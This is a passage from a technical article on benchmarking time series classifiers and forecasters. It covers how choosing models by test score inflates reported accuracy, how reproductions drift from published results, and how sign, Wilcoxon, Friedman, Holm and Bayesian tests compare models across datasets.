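|---|---|---|---|
| HandMovementDirection | 74 | 47.3% | 39.7% |
| DuckDuckGeese | 50 | 56.0% | 49.8% |
| FingerMovements | 100 | 53.0% | 55.2% |
| PenDigits | 3,498 | 97.9% | 99.6% |

On HandMovementDirection, the algorithm's accuracy is 7.6 points higher on the official split than its average across splits. A rival with a true accuracy of 43% would therefore look worse than the algorithm on the official split but better on average.

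PenDigits shows a drawback of resampling. Its test set is far too large for a 1.7-point difference to be due to chance. The official split tests models on writers who are not in the training set, while random splits put the same writers in both sets, which probably makes the task easier. Resampling can therefore create the kind of leakage that the audit of the UCR archive looked for.

A hundred splits also reuse the same cases, so they are not a hundred independent experiments. If a dataset has 30 cases, resampling shows how much the result depends on how those 30 are split, but not how much it might change with a different 30.

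### How papers use the UEA archive

In the survey by Middlehurst and colleagues, 133 of the 155 papers on multivariate classification mention an evaluation on a single train/test split. Only nine use cross-validation, and the protocol is unclear in 16. Only 73 of the 155 come with source code, and the share is lower among papers from 2025, at 20 of 54.

The papers also use different data. Some cut or pad series of unequal length, and papers on foundation models (large models pretrained for many tasks) often use a fixed set of ten datasets. In 25 papers, the comparison includes more algorithms than datasets.

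To see whether the field has progressed, Middlehurst and colleagues compiled published accuracies for six classifiers on the 25 UEA datasets for which all six had results. The Transformer ConvTran has the best average rank, but the older HIVE-COTE 2.0 wins on the most datasets, and the two do not differ significantly. They conclude that the UEA archive may be too small to detect progress reliably. Their enlarged archive, Multiverse, includes a recommended subset for researchers who can't run all of it.

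The same published scores give HIVE-COTE 2.0 an average accuracy of 74.0% and ConvTran 71.4%, a gap of 2.5 points before rounding. About 1.6 points of this gap come from one dataset, EthanolConcentration, where the published accuracies are 77.2% and 36.1%. When Jung and Kim re-ran HIVE-COTE 2.0 on that dataset's official split, the best of three seeds reached only 52.9%, or 139 correct answers compared with the published 203. Using the new score would shrink the gap in average accuracy to 1.6 points. The split was the same, so the cause must be a difference in software or settings.

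### Choosing a model by its test score

In 2016, Bagnall and colleagues complained that published code often omitted the step that chooses a model's settings. This made readers suspect that researchers had simply picked the settings with the lowest test error. Some recent papers do so openly. Jung and Kim used the following procedure for each deep model and dataset:

1. Train one configuration on the full training set for up to 100 epochs (passes through the data), and score it on the test set along the way.
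2. Stop early if ten epochs bring no improvement, and keep the best epoch.
3. Repeat this for every configuration, which for most models means 200 or more.
4. Report the best test score.

The result is the maximum of hundreds or thousands of noisy scores. Suppose a model learns nothing and guesses among three classes, so that its true accuracy is 33.3%. On 15 test cases, it gets five right on average, but some attempts will be luckier. If $X$ is the number of correct answers in one attempt, the expected number in the best of $m$ independent attempts is

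$$E[\text{best}]=\sum_{k=1}^{15}\left(1-P(X<k)^m\right)$$

| Attempts | Expected best score, correct answers | Expected best score, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 33.3% |
| 3 | 6.5 | 43.6% |
| 15 | 8.2 | 54.9% |
| 200 | 10.2 | 67.9% |

With 200 attempts, pure guessing therefore produces a reported accuracy of about 68%.

AtrialFibrillation, like this example, has 15 test cases and three classes. Tenzing and colleagues, who introduced the classifier RTSM, report scores for 16 other deep models on this dataset under two protocols. The models average 66.7% with selection on the test set and 31.7% with selection on separate validation data. Each average is almost exactly what guessing would give under the same protocol.

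Real configurations are not independent, because they tend to get the same cases wrong. For roughly normal scores with a correlation of $r$, the best of 200 exceeds the average by about

$$2.75\sqrt{1-r}\times\text{SE}$$

where SE is the standard error of one accuracy. At $r=0.5$, the guesser's bonus falls from 35 points to about 24. Choosing among epochs as well as configurations pushes the bonus up again.

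Larger test sets reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. At a true accuracy of 90% and a correlation of 0.5, the bonus is about 3.4 points on a test set of 300 cases and about 1.0 point on PenDigits, which has 3,498. Even 1.0 point is as large as many of the gaps papers report.

### The same models under two protocols

In *MambaSL*, Jung and Kim tried to make comparisons fairer by running 20 existing methods on all 30 UEA datasets, alongside their own classifier, MambaSL. Their classifier uses a single layer of Mamba, a network that updates an internal state step by step as it reads a series. They tried a similar number of configurations for most deep models. Eight models designed for forecasting scored 3.04 points higher on average than in earlier papers, which Jung and Kim attribute to tuning. Some of the gain must come from picking the best test score, since on small test sets it is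 often just a few cases.

Those few cases can change the outcome of an ablation. Removing one of MambaSL's four design changes, a wider input filter for long series, raised its average accuracy from 79.8% to 80.2%. Jung and Kim trace this to the two 15-case datasets, AtrialFibrillation and StandWalkJump, where the simpler version got four more cases right in total. On the other 28 datasets, the full model was slightly better.

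Tenzing and colleagues first tested RTSM with the same test-set selection and reused the published scores for the other models. For their main comparison, they retrained RTSM and the 16 other deep models on 80% of each training set and chose configurations and epochs by accuracy on the remaining 20%. The table gives average accuracies over the 30 datasets for RTSM and 15 of the others:

| Model | Test-set selection | Validation-based selection | Drop |
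|---|---|---|---|
| RTSM | 80.82% | 72.81% | 8.0 |
| MambaSL | 79.82% | 71.21% | 8.6 |
| TSCMamba | 78.41% | 71.13% | 7.3 |
| Crossformer | 77.43% | 68.03% | 9.4 |
| TimeMixer++ | 77.28% | 68.29% | 9.0 |
| ModernTCN | 76.94% | 66.55% | 10.4 |
| TimesNet | 76.92% | 69.20% | 7.7 |
| TSLANet | 76.26% | 69.29% | 7.0 |
| GPT4TS | 76.07% | 66.29% | 9.8 |
| ETSformer | 75.72% | 66.04% | 9.7 |
| LightTS | 75.31% | 66.21% | 9.1 |
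| iTransformer | 74.80% | 64.68% | 10.1 |
| PatchTST | 74.73% | 64.40% | 10.3 |
| FEDformer | 74.13% | 64.97% | 9.2 |
| MTS-Mixers | 69.00% | 59.93% | 9.1 |
| DLinear | 68.25% | 63.53% | 4.7 |

The average drop is 8.7 points, several times the size of the gaps between neighboring models. The drops vary across models, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so they also change the gaps. DLinear loses the least, probably in part because there were only 15 configurations of it to choose from.

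RTSM, MambaSL and TSCMamba keep the first three places when selection uses validation data instead of the test set, but the gaps between them change. MambaSL's lead over TSCMamba falls from 1.41 points to 0.08, while RTSM's lead over MambaSL grows from 1.00 to 1.60. Further down, the order changes too. ModernTCN and TimesNet are practically tied under test-set selection, but TimesNet leads by 2.6 points with validation data. Crossformer goes from leading TSLANet by 1.2 points to trailing it by 1.3.

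The 16 models form 120 pairs. In 30 of them, the gap under test-set selection is less than 1.2 points, and 12 of these pairs swap places under the other protocol. If the small gaps contained no information, about 15 would swap. None of the 90 pairs with larger gaps swap places. The 1.2-point threshold comes from these results, so it may not hold in another benchmark.

The choice of datasets also matters. On the ten UEA datasets that many papers use, MambaSL leads RTSM by 0.2 points when selection uses the test set, but RTSM leads by 2.0 points when it uses validation data.

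### What else changed between the protocols

The drop reflects other differences between the protocols as well as test-set selection. The validation protocol sets aside a fifth of the training cases, so the models have less to learn from, which may hurt some architectures more than others. It also uses no early stopping, so every model trains for the full 100 epochs.

InsectWingbeat, with 25,000 training and 25,000 test cases, gives a rough idea of how much these changes matter when data are plentiful. The 16 other deep models lose 1.4 points there on average, compared with 35 on AtrialFibrillation. However, having a fifth less data probably does more harm on small datasets, so the comparison doesn't completely separate the causes.

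Selecting a configuration on validation data removes the upward bias from the reported score, but on the smallest datasets the choice is nearly random. AtrialFibrillation has 15 training cases, which leaves three for validation. Hundreds of configurations will tie on three cases, and the validation loss that breaks the ties is also noisy.

Differences in normalization and training complicate the comparison between RTSM and the other models. RTSM's code rescales the test data with statistics from the training data, while the other models' code rescales each part of the data with its own statistics. RTSM also had its own optimizer and learning rate, and its hyperparameter search included batch size, which was fixed for most of the others. As Tenzing and colleagues note, its lead therefore reflects the whole training setup as much as the architecture.

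In another experiment, which isolates part of the selection effect, Jung and Kim retrained MambaSL on the full training sets but kept the epoch with the lowest training loss instead of the best test score. Its average accuracy fell from 79.8% to 76.8%. Two more runs averaged only 74.3%, probably because the configurations had been chosen partly on the strength of a lucky first run.

The three runs average 75.1%, so MambaSL's accuracy fell 4.7 points with no reduction in training data. Some of that lost accuracy was legitimate, because the lowest training loss can be a poor guide to choosing a model. On LSST, a set of simulated astronomical measurements, MambaSL's accuracy fell from 45.6% to 18.2%, which accounts for 0.9 of the 4.7 points.

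These runs also help judge RTSM's lead, which was measured with a single seed under both protocols. If results on different datasets vary independently, the standard deviations from MambaSL's three runs imply a seed standard deviation of about 0.67 points for its 30-dataset average. StandWalkJump contributes a third of the variance in that average. If RTSM varies as much as MambaSL, the gap between single runs of the two has a standard error of 0.95 points. RTSM's lead is then 1.1 standard errors under test-set selection and 1.7 with validation data. These figures don't include the uncertainty from the choice of test cases.

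### Methods with only three attempts

The benchmark in *MambaSL* also includes classifiers with fixed settings. One is ROCKET, which applies thousands of random filters to a series and feeds the results to a linear classifier. Another entry combines two related methods, Hydra and MultiRocket. For these methods and HIVE-COTE 2.0, Jung and Kim ran three seeds per dataset and reported the best result, so they chose among three scores, compared with hundreds for most deep models.

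In the guessing example, the best of 200 attempts scores 24 points higher than the best of three. A gain of that size on one dataset raises a 30-dataset average by 0.8 points. The actual gap on AtrialFibrillation is larger. The four methods with three seeds average 15%, and the 16 deep models average 66.7%.

Jung and Kim also report means over three runs, with MambaSL's epoch chosen by training loss. The averages over the 30 datasets are:

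| Method | Best test score | Mean of three runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaSL | 79.8% | 75.1% | 4.7 |
| MultiRocket + Hydra | 76.3% | 75.2% | 1.1 |
| Hydra | 77.1% | 74.0% | 3.1 |
| HIVE-COTE 2.0 | 76.9% | 73.8% | 3.1 |
| ROCKET | 73.3% | 72.5% | 0.8 |

MambaSL's 3.5-point lead over the combination of MultiRocket and Hydra becomes a 0.06-point deficit. The order of the fixed methods also changes. Hydra alone has the highest best-of-three score of the four, but its scores vary a lot between seeds, so the steadier combination has a mean 1.2 points higher.

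The main comparison by Tenzing and colleagues includes only deep models. With settings selected on validation data, RTSM scores 72.8%, below the 75.2% for MultiRocket and Hydra combined, which had the full training sets. RTSM might close that gap if it were retrained on all the training data after its settings were chosen. RTSM leads the combination by 4.5 points when results are selected on the test set, but this is weak evidence that it is better, because RTSM had 240 configurations to select from and the combination had three seeds.

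### Running the same code years later

Even with identical code and rules, a score can change when the software libraries and hardware do. Feofanov, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *Turning TS2Vec into a Foundation Model for Time Series Classification*, measured this for TS2Vec, a method from 2022 that learns to represent series without labels and then trains a simple classifier on the result. They ran the released code without any edits, but with newer libraries and on different hardware. Their figures are means over three seeds, except that the published figures come from the original paper:

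| Benchmark | Measure | Published | Re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 UCR datasets | Accuracy | 83.0% | 82.57% |
| 29 UEA datasets | Accuracy | 71.2% | 70.55% |
| Forecasting, one channel | MSE | 0.209 | 0.2056 |
| Forecasting, several channels | MSE | 0.828 | 0.8441 |

The accuracies fell by 0.4 and 0.65 points. The forecasting error fell by 1.6% with one channel and rose by 1.9% with several. These shifts are as large as many published gaps, although the method did not change. Feofanov and colleagues attribute them more to the new libraries and hardware than to the seeds. The evidence is not conclusive for the UEA result, because 0.65 points would be less than one standard error if TS2Vec's average varied between seeds as much as MambaSL's.

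Re-running the classifiers changed their ranks more than their accuracies. On the UEA datasets, TS2Vec's average rank among six methods worsened from 2.40 to 2.78, and its lead over the runner-up shrank from 0.72 to 0.26 ranks. Three datasets caused most of the change, though accuracy on each differed by less than two points.

This is still a close reproduction. Jung and Kim cite an earlier re-evaluation in which TS2Vec and GPT4TS scored, on average, more than nine points below the results in their original papers. Since the unmodified TS2Vec code comes within a point of its published score, its much larger drop in that re-evaluation probably came from a different setup.

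Results on individual datasets can be much less stable. In a separate test, Feofanov and colleagues retrained TS2Vec on all 128 UCR datasets with their own version of the protocol and missed the published accuracy by more than five points on eight of them. On Car, where the published figure is 83.3%, their first run reached 70.0%. Four more seeds gave 78.3%, 71.7%, 83.3% and 70.0%, so one of the five runs matched the published figure. On PLAID, a dataset of household appliances, no run came within ten points of the published 56.1%.

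The difference between published and re-run scores affects their own main claim. Their new model, TS2Vec-FM, averages 83.32% on the 128 datasets. This is significantly higher than their re-run of TS2Vec, by 1.22 points, but only 0.45 points above the published score, which is not a significant difference. The re-run scored 0.77 points below the published figure, and this gap is nearly two thirds of the 1.22-point lead. They also chose the new model's training epoch by its accuracy on the UCR archive, but that mattered less than the choice of baseline score, since accuracy differed by only about 0.4 points between the epochs they report.

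## Testing a difference across many datasets

McNemar's test and the Diebold-Mariano test compare two trained models on a single dataset. But most papers claim that one architecture is better in general, and they support this claim with scores from 14, 30 or even 128 datasets. Testing it requires a test that treats each dataset as a single observation.

### One pair of scores per dataset

*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) popularized the usual tests in machine learning. Each dataset supplies one score per model, so comparing two models on 14 datasets gives a sample of 14 differences, however many test cases each dataset has. The null hypothesis is that the datasets are independent draws from a larger population in which neither model tends to do better.

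Demšar requires each score to be a reliable estimate of the model's performance on that dataset, which a single run often doesn't provide. But luck with seeds and test cases varies between datasets and is equally likely to favor either model, so it mostly hides real differences and seldom creates false ones. A bias in the evaluation protocol, however, favors the same model on every dataset, and the test can't distinguish it from a real difference.

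Demšar advises against comparing average scores across datasets, with or without a paired t-test, because scores on different datasets may not be comparable and one extreme result can outweigh all the others. This happens with iPatch, the hybrid of iTransformer and PatchTST that Brigato and colleagues built for their re-evaluation. Its average MSE over 14 datasets is 0.604, 6% higher than iTransformer's 0.570, but it has the lower MSE on 11 of them. MotorImagery, a dataset of brain recordings on which errors are unusually large, accounts for nine tenths of the difference between the averages.

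### The sign test

The sign test only counts wins. If neither model tends to do better, each has a 50% chance of winning on any dataset. When the better model wins on $w$ of $N$ datasets, the two-sided p-value is

$$p=2\sum_{k=w}^{N}\binom{N}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{N}$$

The test splits ties evenly between the models.

Brigato and colleagues applied the sign test to iPatch and iTransformer, reported a p-value of 0.05 for iPatch's 11 wins out of 14, and concluded that iPatch is significantly better. If each model were equally likely to win, the exact probability of iPatch winning 11 or more would be 470/16,384, or 0.029. This is the one-sided p-value. The two-sided value, which also counts equally large wins for iTransformer, is 0.057, just above the 5% level. A one-sided test is defensible here because iPatch was meant to improve on iTransformer, but the result is borderline because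 its significance depends on that choice.

The count is also fragile. On AustraliaRainfall and ETTh2, iPatch's MSE is lower by only 0.05% and 0.13%. If either result went the other way, the two-sided p-value would rise to 0.18. The 11 wins also include all four ETT datasets, which come from the same two electricity transformers. Counting these four as one win leaves 8 wins out of 11, with a p-value of 0.23.

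### The Wilcoxon signed-rank test

A win by 0.05% counts as much in the sign test as a loss by 20%. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test takes size into account, but only through ranks, so one huge difference can't dominate. It works as follows:

1. Calculate the difference between the two models on each dataset.
2. Rank the differences from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs. Equal differences share the average of their ranks.
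3. Add up the ranks of the datasets on which the first model wins, $R^+$, and of those on which it loses, $R^-$.
4. Compare the smaller sum, $T$, with a table of critical values.

The table shows the calculation for iPatch and iTransformer, using the mean MSEs of Brigato and colleagues:

| Dataset | iTransformer | iPatch | Reduction with iPatch | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AustraliaRainfall | 0.8493 | 0.8489 | 0.0004 | 1 |
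| ETTh2 | 0.3784 | 0.3779 | 0.0005 | 2 |
| TDBrain | 0.9783 | 0.9773 | 0.0010 | 3 |
| BenzeneConcentration | 0.0117 | 0.0100 | 0.0017 | 4 |
| ETTm2 | 0.1661 | 0.1636 | 0.0025 | 5 |
| ETTm1 | 0.4080 | 0.4051 | 0.0029 | 6 |
| ETTh1 | 0.4244 | 0.4192 | 0.0052 | 7 |
| Weather | 0.2385 | 0.2320 | 0.0065 | 8 |
| BeijingAir | 0.5801 | 0.5724 | 0.0077 | 9 |
| Electricity | 0.1655 | 0.1734 | −0.0079 | 10 |
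| KDDCup2018 | 1.0882 | 1.0793 | 0.0089 | 11 |
| PedestrianCounts | 0.2947 | 0.2842 | 0.0105 | 12 |
| Exchange | 0.6995 | 0.7849 | −0.0854 | 13 |
| MotorImagery | 1.6916 | 2.1346 | −0.4430 | 14 |

The three losses have ranks 10, 13 and 14, so $R^-=37$. The wins add up to $R^+=68$. The test statistic $T$ is the smaller sum, 37. With 14 datasets, $T$ must be 21 or less for significance at the 5% level, so the difference is not significant, with a p-value of about 0.36.

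For more than about 25 datasets, a normal approximation replaces the table:

$$z=\frac{T-\frac{1}{4}N(N+1)}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{24}N(N+1)(2N+1)}}$$

The result is significant at the 5% level if $z$ is below −1.96.

The ranking assumes that a difference of 0.01 means about the same on every dataset, which is doubtful for MSE. On BenzeneConcentration, a reduction of 0.0017 is about 15% of the error, while on KDDCup2018 a reduction of 0.0089 is less than 1%. Ranking the relative differences instead moves BenzeneConcentration from 4th to 13th, but the ranks of the three losses still add up to 37.

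Demšar compared a decision-tree method with and without tuning on 14 datasets. The tuned version won on ten, lost on two and tied on two. The sign test splits the ties evenly, which gives 11 wins and 3 losses, the same record as iPatch. Both of the tuned version's losses were small, so $T$ was only 12 and the Wilcoxon test found a significant difference. Two of iPatch's losses, however, are larger than any of its wins. The evidence suggests that iPatch may beat iTransformer by small amounts on most datasets of this kind, but it does not show that iPatch is the better choice overall.

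### The Friedman test and critical difference diagrams

With more than two models, the usual first step is the Friedman test, which asks whether there are any differences among them at all. It ranks the models on each dataset, with 1 for the best. For $k$ models on $N$ datasets, where $R_j$ is the sum of model $j$'s ranks, the statistic is

$$\chi_F^2=\frac{12}{Nk(k+1)}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(R_j-\frac{N(k+1)}{2}\right)^2$$

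If all models are equally good, this approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom.

Brigato and colleagues applied the test to iPatch and the five models from their main comparison. Their win counts imply these rank sums:

| Model | Rank sum | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| iPatch | 43 | 3.07 |
| TimeXer | 48 | 3.43 |
| PatchTST | 49 | 3.50 |
| TimeMixer | 50 | 3.57 |
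| DLinear | 52 | 3.71 |
| iTransformer | 52 | 3.71 |

If the six models were equally good, each would have an expected rank sum of 49. The squared deviations from 49 add up to 56, so the statistic is $12\times56/588=1.14$, below the 11.07 needed for significance at the 5% level. The p-value is 0.95, so six equally good models would show differences at least this large 95% of the time.

If the Friedman test finds a difference, a follow-up test looks for the pairs responsible. In the Nemenyi test, two models differ significantly if their average ranks are at least this far apart:

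$$CD=q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

The critical difference is the smallest gap in average rank between two models that counts as significant. Its multiplier $q$ allows for the number of pairs compared and is 2.85 for six models at the 5% level. With 14 datasets, the critical difference is 2.02 ranks, but the best and worst of the six models are only 0.64 ranks apart. A gap of 0.64 would need about 138 datasets to be significant.

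A critical difference diagram places the models along a line by average rank, with a thick bar joining models that do not differ significantly. Demšar introduced the diagram, and papers on time series classification now use it routinely. Newer versions keep the average ranks but use Wilcoxon tests to place the bars.

### Holm's correction

Six models form 15 pairs. If all the models were equally good and the 15 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 54%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of tests. Holm's correction gives the same protection but rejects at least as many null hypotheses. It sorts the $n$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $i$-th with

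$$\frac{0.05}{n+1-i}$$

It stops at the first p-value above its threshold and treats that result and all later ones as not significant.

Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023), in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, give Wilcoxon p-values for five classifiers on 108 UCR datasets. Besides ROCKET, MultiRocket and ResNet, they include InceptionTime, an ensemble of convolutional networks, and its variant H-InceptionTime. The thresholds follow from Holm's rule:

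| Pair, better model first | Gap in average accuracy, points | p-value | Holm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the other four and ResNet | 2.8 to 4.4 | 0.0001 or less | 0.0050 to 0.0071 |
| MultiRocket and InceptionTime | 1.60 | 0.0008 | 0.0083 |
| MultiRocket and ROCKET | 1.19 | 0.0023 | 0.0100 |
| MultiRocket and H-InceptionTime | 1.27 | 0.0149 | 0.0125 |
| H-InceptionTime and InceptionTime | 0.33 | 0.0489 | Not reached |
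| ROCKET and InceptionTime | 0.41 | 0.1549 | Not reached |
| ROCKET and H-InceptionTime | 0.08 | 0.7452 | Not reached |

The procedure stops at MultiRocket and H-InceptionTime, so six of the ten pairs differ significantly. In the diagram, one bar joins MultiRocket to H-InceptionTime and another joins H-InceptionTime to ROCKET, but no bar joins MultiRocket to ROCKET. A bar means only that the data don't clearly separate two models, not that the models are equal, so the missing bar is not a contradiction.

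The iPatch result is also not significant after this correction. With 15 pairs, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.0033. Twelve wins out of 14 give 0.013 two-sided, or 0.0065 one-sided, so iPatch would have needed 13 wins. Brigato and colleagues could reasonably argue that they designed iPatch to improve on iTransformer, so this was a planned comparison rather than the best of 15. Even without the correction, though, the result is borderline.

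García and Herrera (2008) describe more powerful procedures for comparing every pair, along with adjusted p-values that already include the correction.

### What 14 datasets can detect

A nonsignificant result doesn't show that two models are equal. The test may simply have too few datasets to find the difference. The table shows how often a two-sided sign test at the 5% level would detect a model that truly wins on a given share of datasets:

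| True share of wins | 14 datasets | 30 datasets | 100 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4% | 18% | 46% |
| 70% | 16% | 59% | 98% |
| 80% | 45% | 94% | Over 99% |
| 90% | 84% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

With 14 datasets, a model needs a true win rate of about 89% for the test to have 80% power. The test misses a true win rate of 70%, which would matter to most users, five times out of six. If a model had to win on 13 of the 14 datasets to pass Holm's strictest threshold, even one with a true win rate of 90% would pass only 58% of the time. The Wilcoxon test is generally more powerful, but it can't make up for such a small sample.

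The Friedman p-value of 0.95 is good evidence against a single dominant model, since a model that nearly always came first would have stood out even on 14 datasets. It is much weaker evidence against moderate differences, and the test does not account for the size of a win, such as iTransformer's on MotorImagery. The p-value therefore does not mean there is a 95% probability that the six models are equal.

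### RTSM on 30 datasets

Tenzing and colleagues used one-sided Wilcoxon tests to compare RTSM with the 16 other deep models on the 30 UEA datasets. These are the results for five of its rivals in the main comparison, which selected models on validation data and used one seed:

| Rival | RTSM's lead, points | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| MambaSL | 1.6 | 0.238 |
| TSCMamba | 1.7 | 0.087 |
| TSLANet | 3.5 | 0.162 |
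| TimesNet | 3.6 | 0.029 |
| Crossformer | 4.8 | 0.006 |

If RTSM and MambaSL were equally good, RTSM would do at least this well in about 24% of such comparisons. The two-sided p-value is twice that, about 0.48. Tenzing and colleagues accurately describe RTSM's average as the highest observed, but the test doesn't show that RTSM is better than MambaSL.

RTSM wins on 15 datasets, loses on 11 and ties on four. Its average lead of 1.60 points depends on three datasets, LSST (where it leads by 24 points), PEMS-SF (15) and EigenWorms (13). Together they add 1.75 points to the average gap, so RTSM is slightly behind on average over the other 27. On PEMS-SF, nearly half of the test cases duplicate training cases.

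RTSM leads TSLANet and TimesNet by almost the same average margin, but only its lead over TimesNet has a p-value below 0.05. TSLANet scored 10% on InsectWingbeat, no better than guessing among the ten classes, and 27% on HandMovementDirection, where RTSM scored 58%. These two datasets account for 2.8 points of RTSM's 3.5-point average lead over TSLANet. The Wilcoxon test limits their influence, so the evidence for a difference is weaker than the average suggests.

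The p-values for 12 of the 16 rivals are below 0.05. Holm's correction would remove TimesNet from this group and leave 11. The other four rivals, MambaSL, TSLANet, TSCMamba and InterpGN (a network that also uses short characteristic patterns), have p-values above 0.05 even without a correction.

Using a single seed doesn't invalidate these tests. Each dataset has its own training run, so chance effects from the seed and the test cases add to the variation among the 30 differences, which the Wilcoxon test takes into account. This added variation lowers the test's power, and more seeds might reveal a real lead over MambaSL. But more seeds wouldn't remove the effect of RTSM's separate optimizer, learning rate and normalization.

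### How other models can change the result

The Nemenyi test's result for models A and B depends on model C, though it shouldn't. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) shows this with an invented example. A scores 80% on ten datasets and 50% on another ten, while B does the reverse, so no test on these two alone would find a difference.

Adding three more models can make the difference between A and B significant, even though their scores stay the same. If all three fall between A and B on the ten datasets where B beats A, B is four ranks ahead on each. If none does on the ten where A beats B, A is only one rank ahead on each. B's average rank is then better by 1.5, which exceeds the critical difference of 1.4.

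Adding models can also hide a real difference. In a simulation with 20 datasets, the sign test had a 94% chance of detecting that B was better than A. With three much stronger models added to the comparison, the test based on average ranks had less than a 5% chance of detecting it. The same problem occurs with real data. Benavoli and colleagues compared naive Bayes with a more elaborate version of it on 54 datasets, adding two of five other classifiers each time. The average-rank test found a significant difference with seven of the ten possible pairs of added classifiers. The Wilcoxon test gives a p-value of 0.0002 whichever pair is added.

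This matters for deep learning papers because many include several variants of the new model. If the weaker variants rank just behind the main one, they push a rival further down the ranking on datasets where the main model beats it, but leave the gap unchanged where the rival wins. Adding them can therefore improve the new model's average rank relative to the rival, even if researchers had good reasons to include them.

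Benavoli and colleagues recommend the sign or Wilcoxon test for each pair, with a correction for the number of tests. But the correction makes each pair's result depend partly on which other models are in the comparison. When only MultiRocket, H-InceptionTime and InceptionTime are compared, the p-values are 0.0008, 0.0149 and 0.0489. These are below the Holm thresholds of 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three pairs differ significantly. When ROCKET and ResNet are added, only one of those three pairs does.

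Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues tested this more widely by adding every possible set of four classifiers from a pool of 19 to four strong ones. The 3,876 combinations produced four different patterns of significance among the original four. They therefore argue against any correction. Corrections make real differences harder to find, and a researcher could add models until a new one is "not significantly" worse than the best. A proper correction would also have to count every variant the researchers tried and discarded, which nobody can do in practice.

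Their alternative is the multi-comparison matrix, a grid with one cell for each pair of models. Each cell shows the average difference in score, the numbers of wins, ties and losses, and an uncorrected Wilcoxon p-value. The models appear in order of average score. Adding a model creates new cells without changing the existing ones.

Ordering models by average score brings back the weakness that Demšar warned about. The effect is limited for accuracy, which can't exceed 100%, but with MSE a single dataset such as MotorImagery could determine the whole order. The cells are still useful. The cell comparing iPatch with iTransformer would show that iPatch has an average MSE 0.035 higher, with 11 wins, 3 losses, and a p-value of 0.36. A reader would see at once that iPatch wins on more datasets despite its worse average.

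The disagreement over corrections is partly about what the reader wants to know. A reader who set out to compare two particular models can use the uncorrected p-value, but one who scans a matrix of 15 pairs for significant results needs a correction, because a few low p-values are likely to appear by chance.

### Bayesian tests and practical equivalence

None of these tests gives the probability that one model is better than another. *Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016) argues that machine learning should therefore abandon significance tests. Its co-authors include Demšar, who had introduced the critical difference diagram ten years earlier. They point out that no two classifiers are exactly equal, so enough data will make almost any difference significant.

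Their examples compare naive Bayes with a refinement of it, using repeated cross-validation on single datasets. On a hepatitis dataset, the p-value fell from 0.077 with 15 results to 0.048 with 100, although the differences in accuracy were all below one point. On two other datasets, the p-values were almost the same, 0.62 and 0.60, but most differences were close to zero on one and more spread out on the other. Only the former gives much reason to think that the classifiers perform alike, and the p-values don't show this.

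Benavoli and colleagues prefer Bayesian tests, which estimate the probabilities directly. These tests use a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter, such as less than one percentage point of accuracy. The Bayesian signed-rank test is the counterpart of the Wilcoxon test. It gives each dataset a random weight $\omega_i$, with all weights adding up to 1, and averages the differences $z_i$ and $z_j$ for every pair of datasets. The share of these averages within a region of half-width $r$ is

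$$\theta_e=\sum_i\sum_j\omega_i\omega_j\,\mathbf{1}\!\left[-r<\frac{z_i+z_j}{2}<r\right]$$

Two similar sums give the shares below and above the region. The test repeats this with thousands of sets of random weights. The probability that one model is practically better is the fraction of repetitions in which its share is the largest, and the probability of equivalence is calculated the same way.

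In a single round with equal weights, 41% of the pairwise averages favor iPatch and 34% favor iTransformer, while 25% fall within the region where the relative difference in MSE is less than 1% and treated as negligible. No share is close to dominating, so the data leave open whether iPatch is better, iTransformer is better or the two are practically equivalent.

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues ran the full test on ROCKET and InceptionTime over their 108 datasets. It gave a 77.7% probability that ROCKET is practically better, a 17.3% probability that the two are equivalent, and a 5% probability that InceptionTime is practically better. The Wilcoxon test gave a p-value of 0.15 for the same pair. The data favor ROCKET, though not conclusively. A reader who saw only the p-value might have concluded that there was no difference.

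The result depends on the width of the region, and a difference of one percentage point matters far more at 98% accuracy than at 65%. Researchers could also widen the region after seeing the results to make two models look equivalent. Like the other tests, this one assumes that the datasets are independent, so it still treats the four ETT datasets as four independent datasets.

### Small but consistent gains

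A gain too small to detect on any single dataset can still be real. Suppose a new classifier is better by 0.5 percentage points on every dataset, but random variation in seeds and test cases gives each measured gap a standard deviation of 2 points. The classifier would win on about 60% of datasets. With 14 datasets, the average gap would have a standard error of 0.53 points, so the gain would be less than one standard error. With 108 datasets, the standard error would fall to 0.19 points, and the same gain would be 2.6 standard errors.

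Two versions of one model tend to succeed and fail on the same datasets, so a small difference between them can be easier to detect. Paired comparisons on a single test set have the same advantage. This may explain the result for H-InceptionTime, which beats InceptionTime by only 0.33 points on average, with 51 wins, 21 ties and 36 losses, and an uncorrected p-value of 0.049. ROCKET's lead over InceptionTime is larger, at 0.41 points, but the p-value is 0.15.

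A consistent gain can still be too small to be useful. A model that was better by 0.01 percentage points on all 14 datasets would have a sign-test p-value of 0.0001, but on a test set of 10,000 cases it would get only one more answer right. Few people would want the new model if it took twice as long to train.

An unfair protocol can also produce a significant result. In the results of Tenzing and colleagues, RTSM leads the combination of MultiRocket and Hydra by 4.5 points, with a one-sided p-value of 0.014. But that comparison used test-set selection, and RTSM had far more attempts. It had this advantage on every dataset, so the significance test couldn't distinguish the effect of extra attempts from that of a better architecture.

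## What public forecasting leaderboards can separate

The neural forecasters in the re-evaluations were trained separately on each dataset. A pretrained forecaster, also called a time series foundation model, is trained once on a large mixture of series and then forecasts new ones without further training. Developers submit their models' results to public leaderboards, where small gaps depend heavily on which datasets the leaderboard includes.

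### How the boards score models

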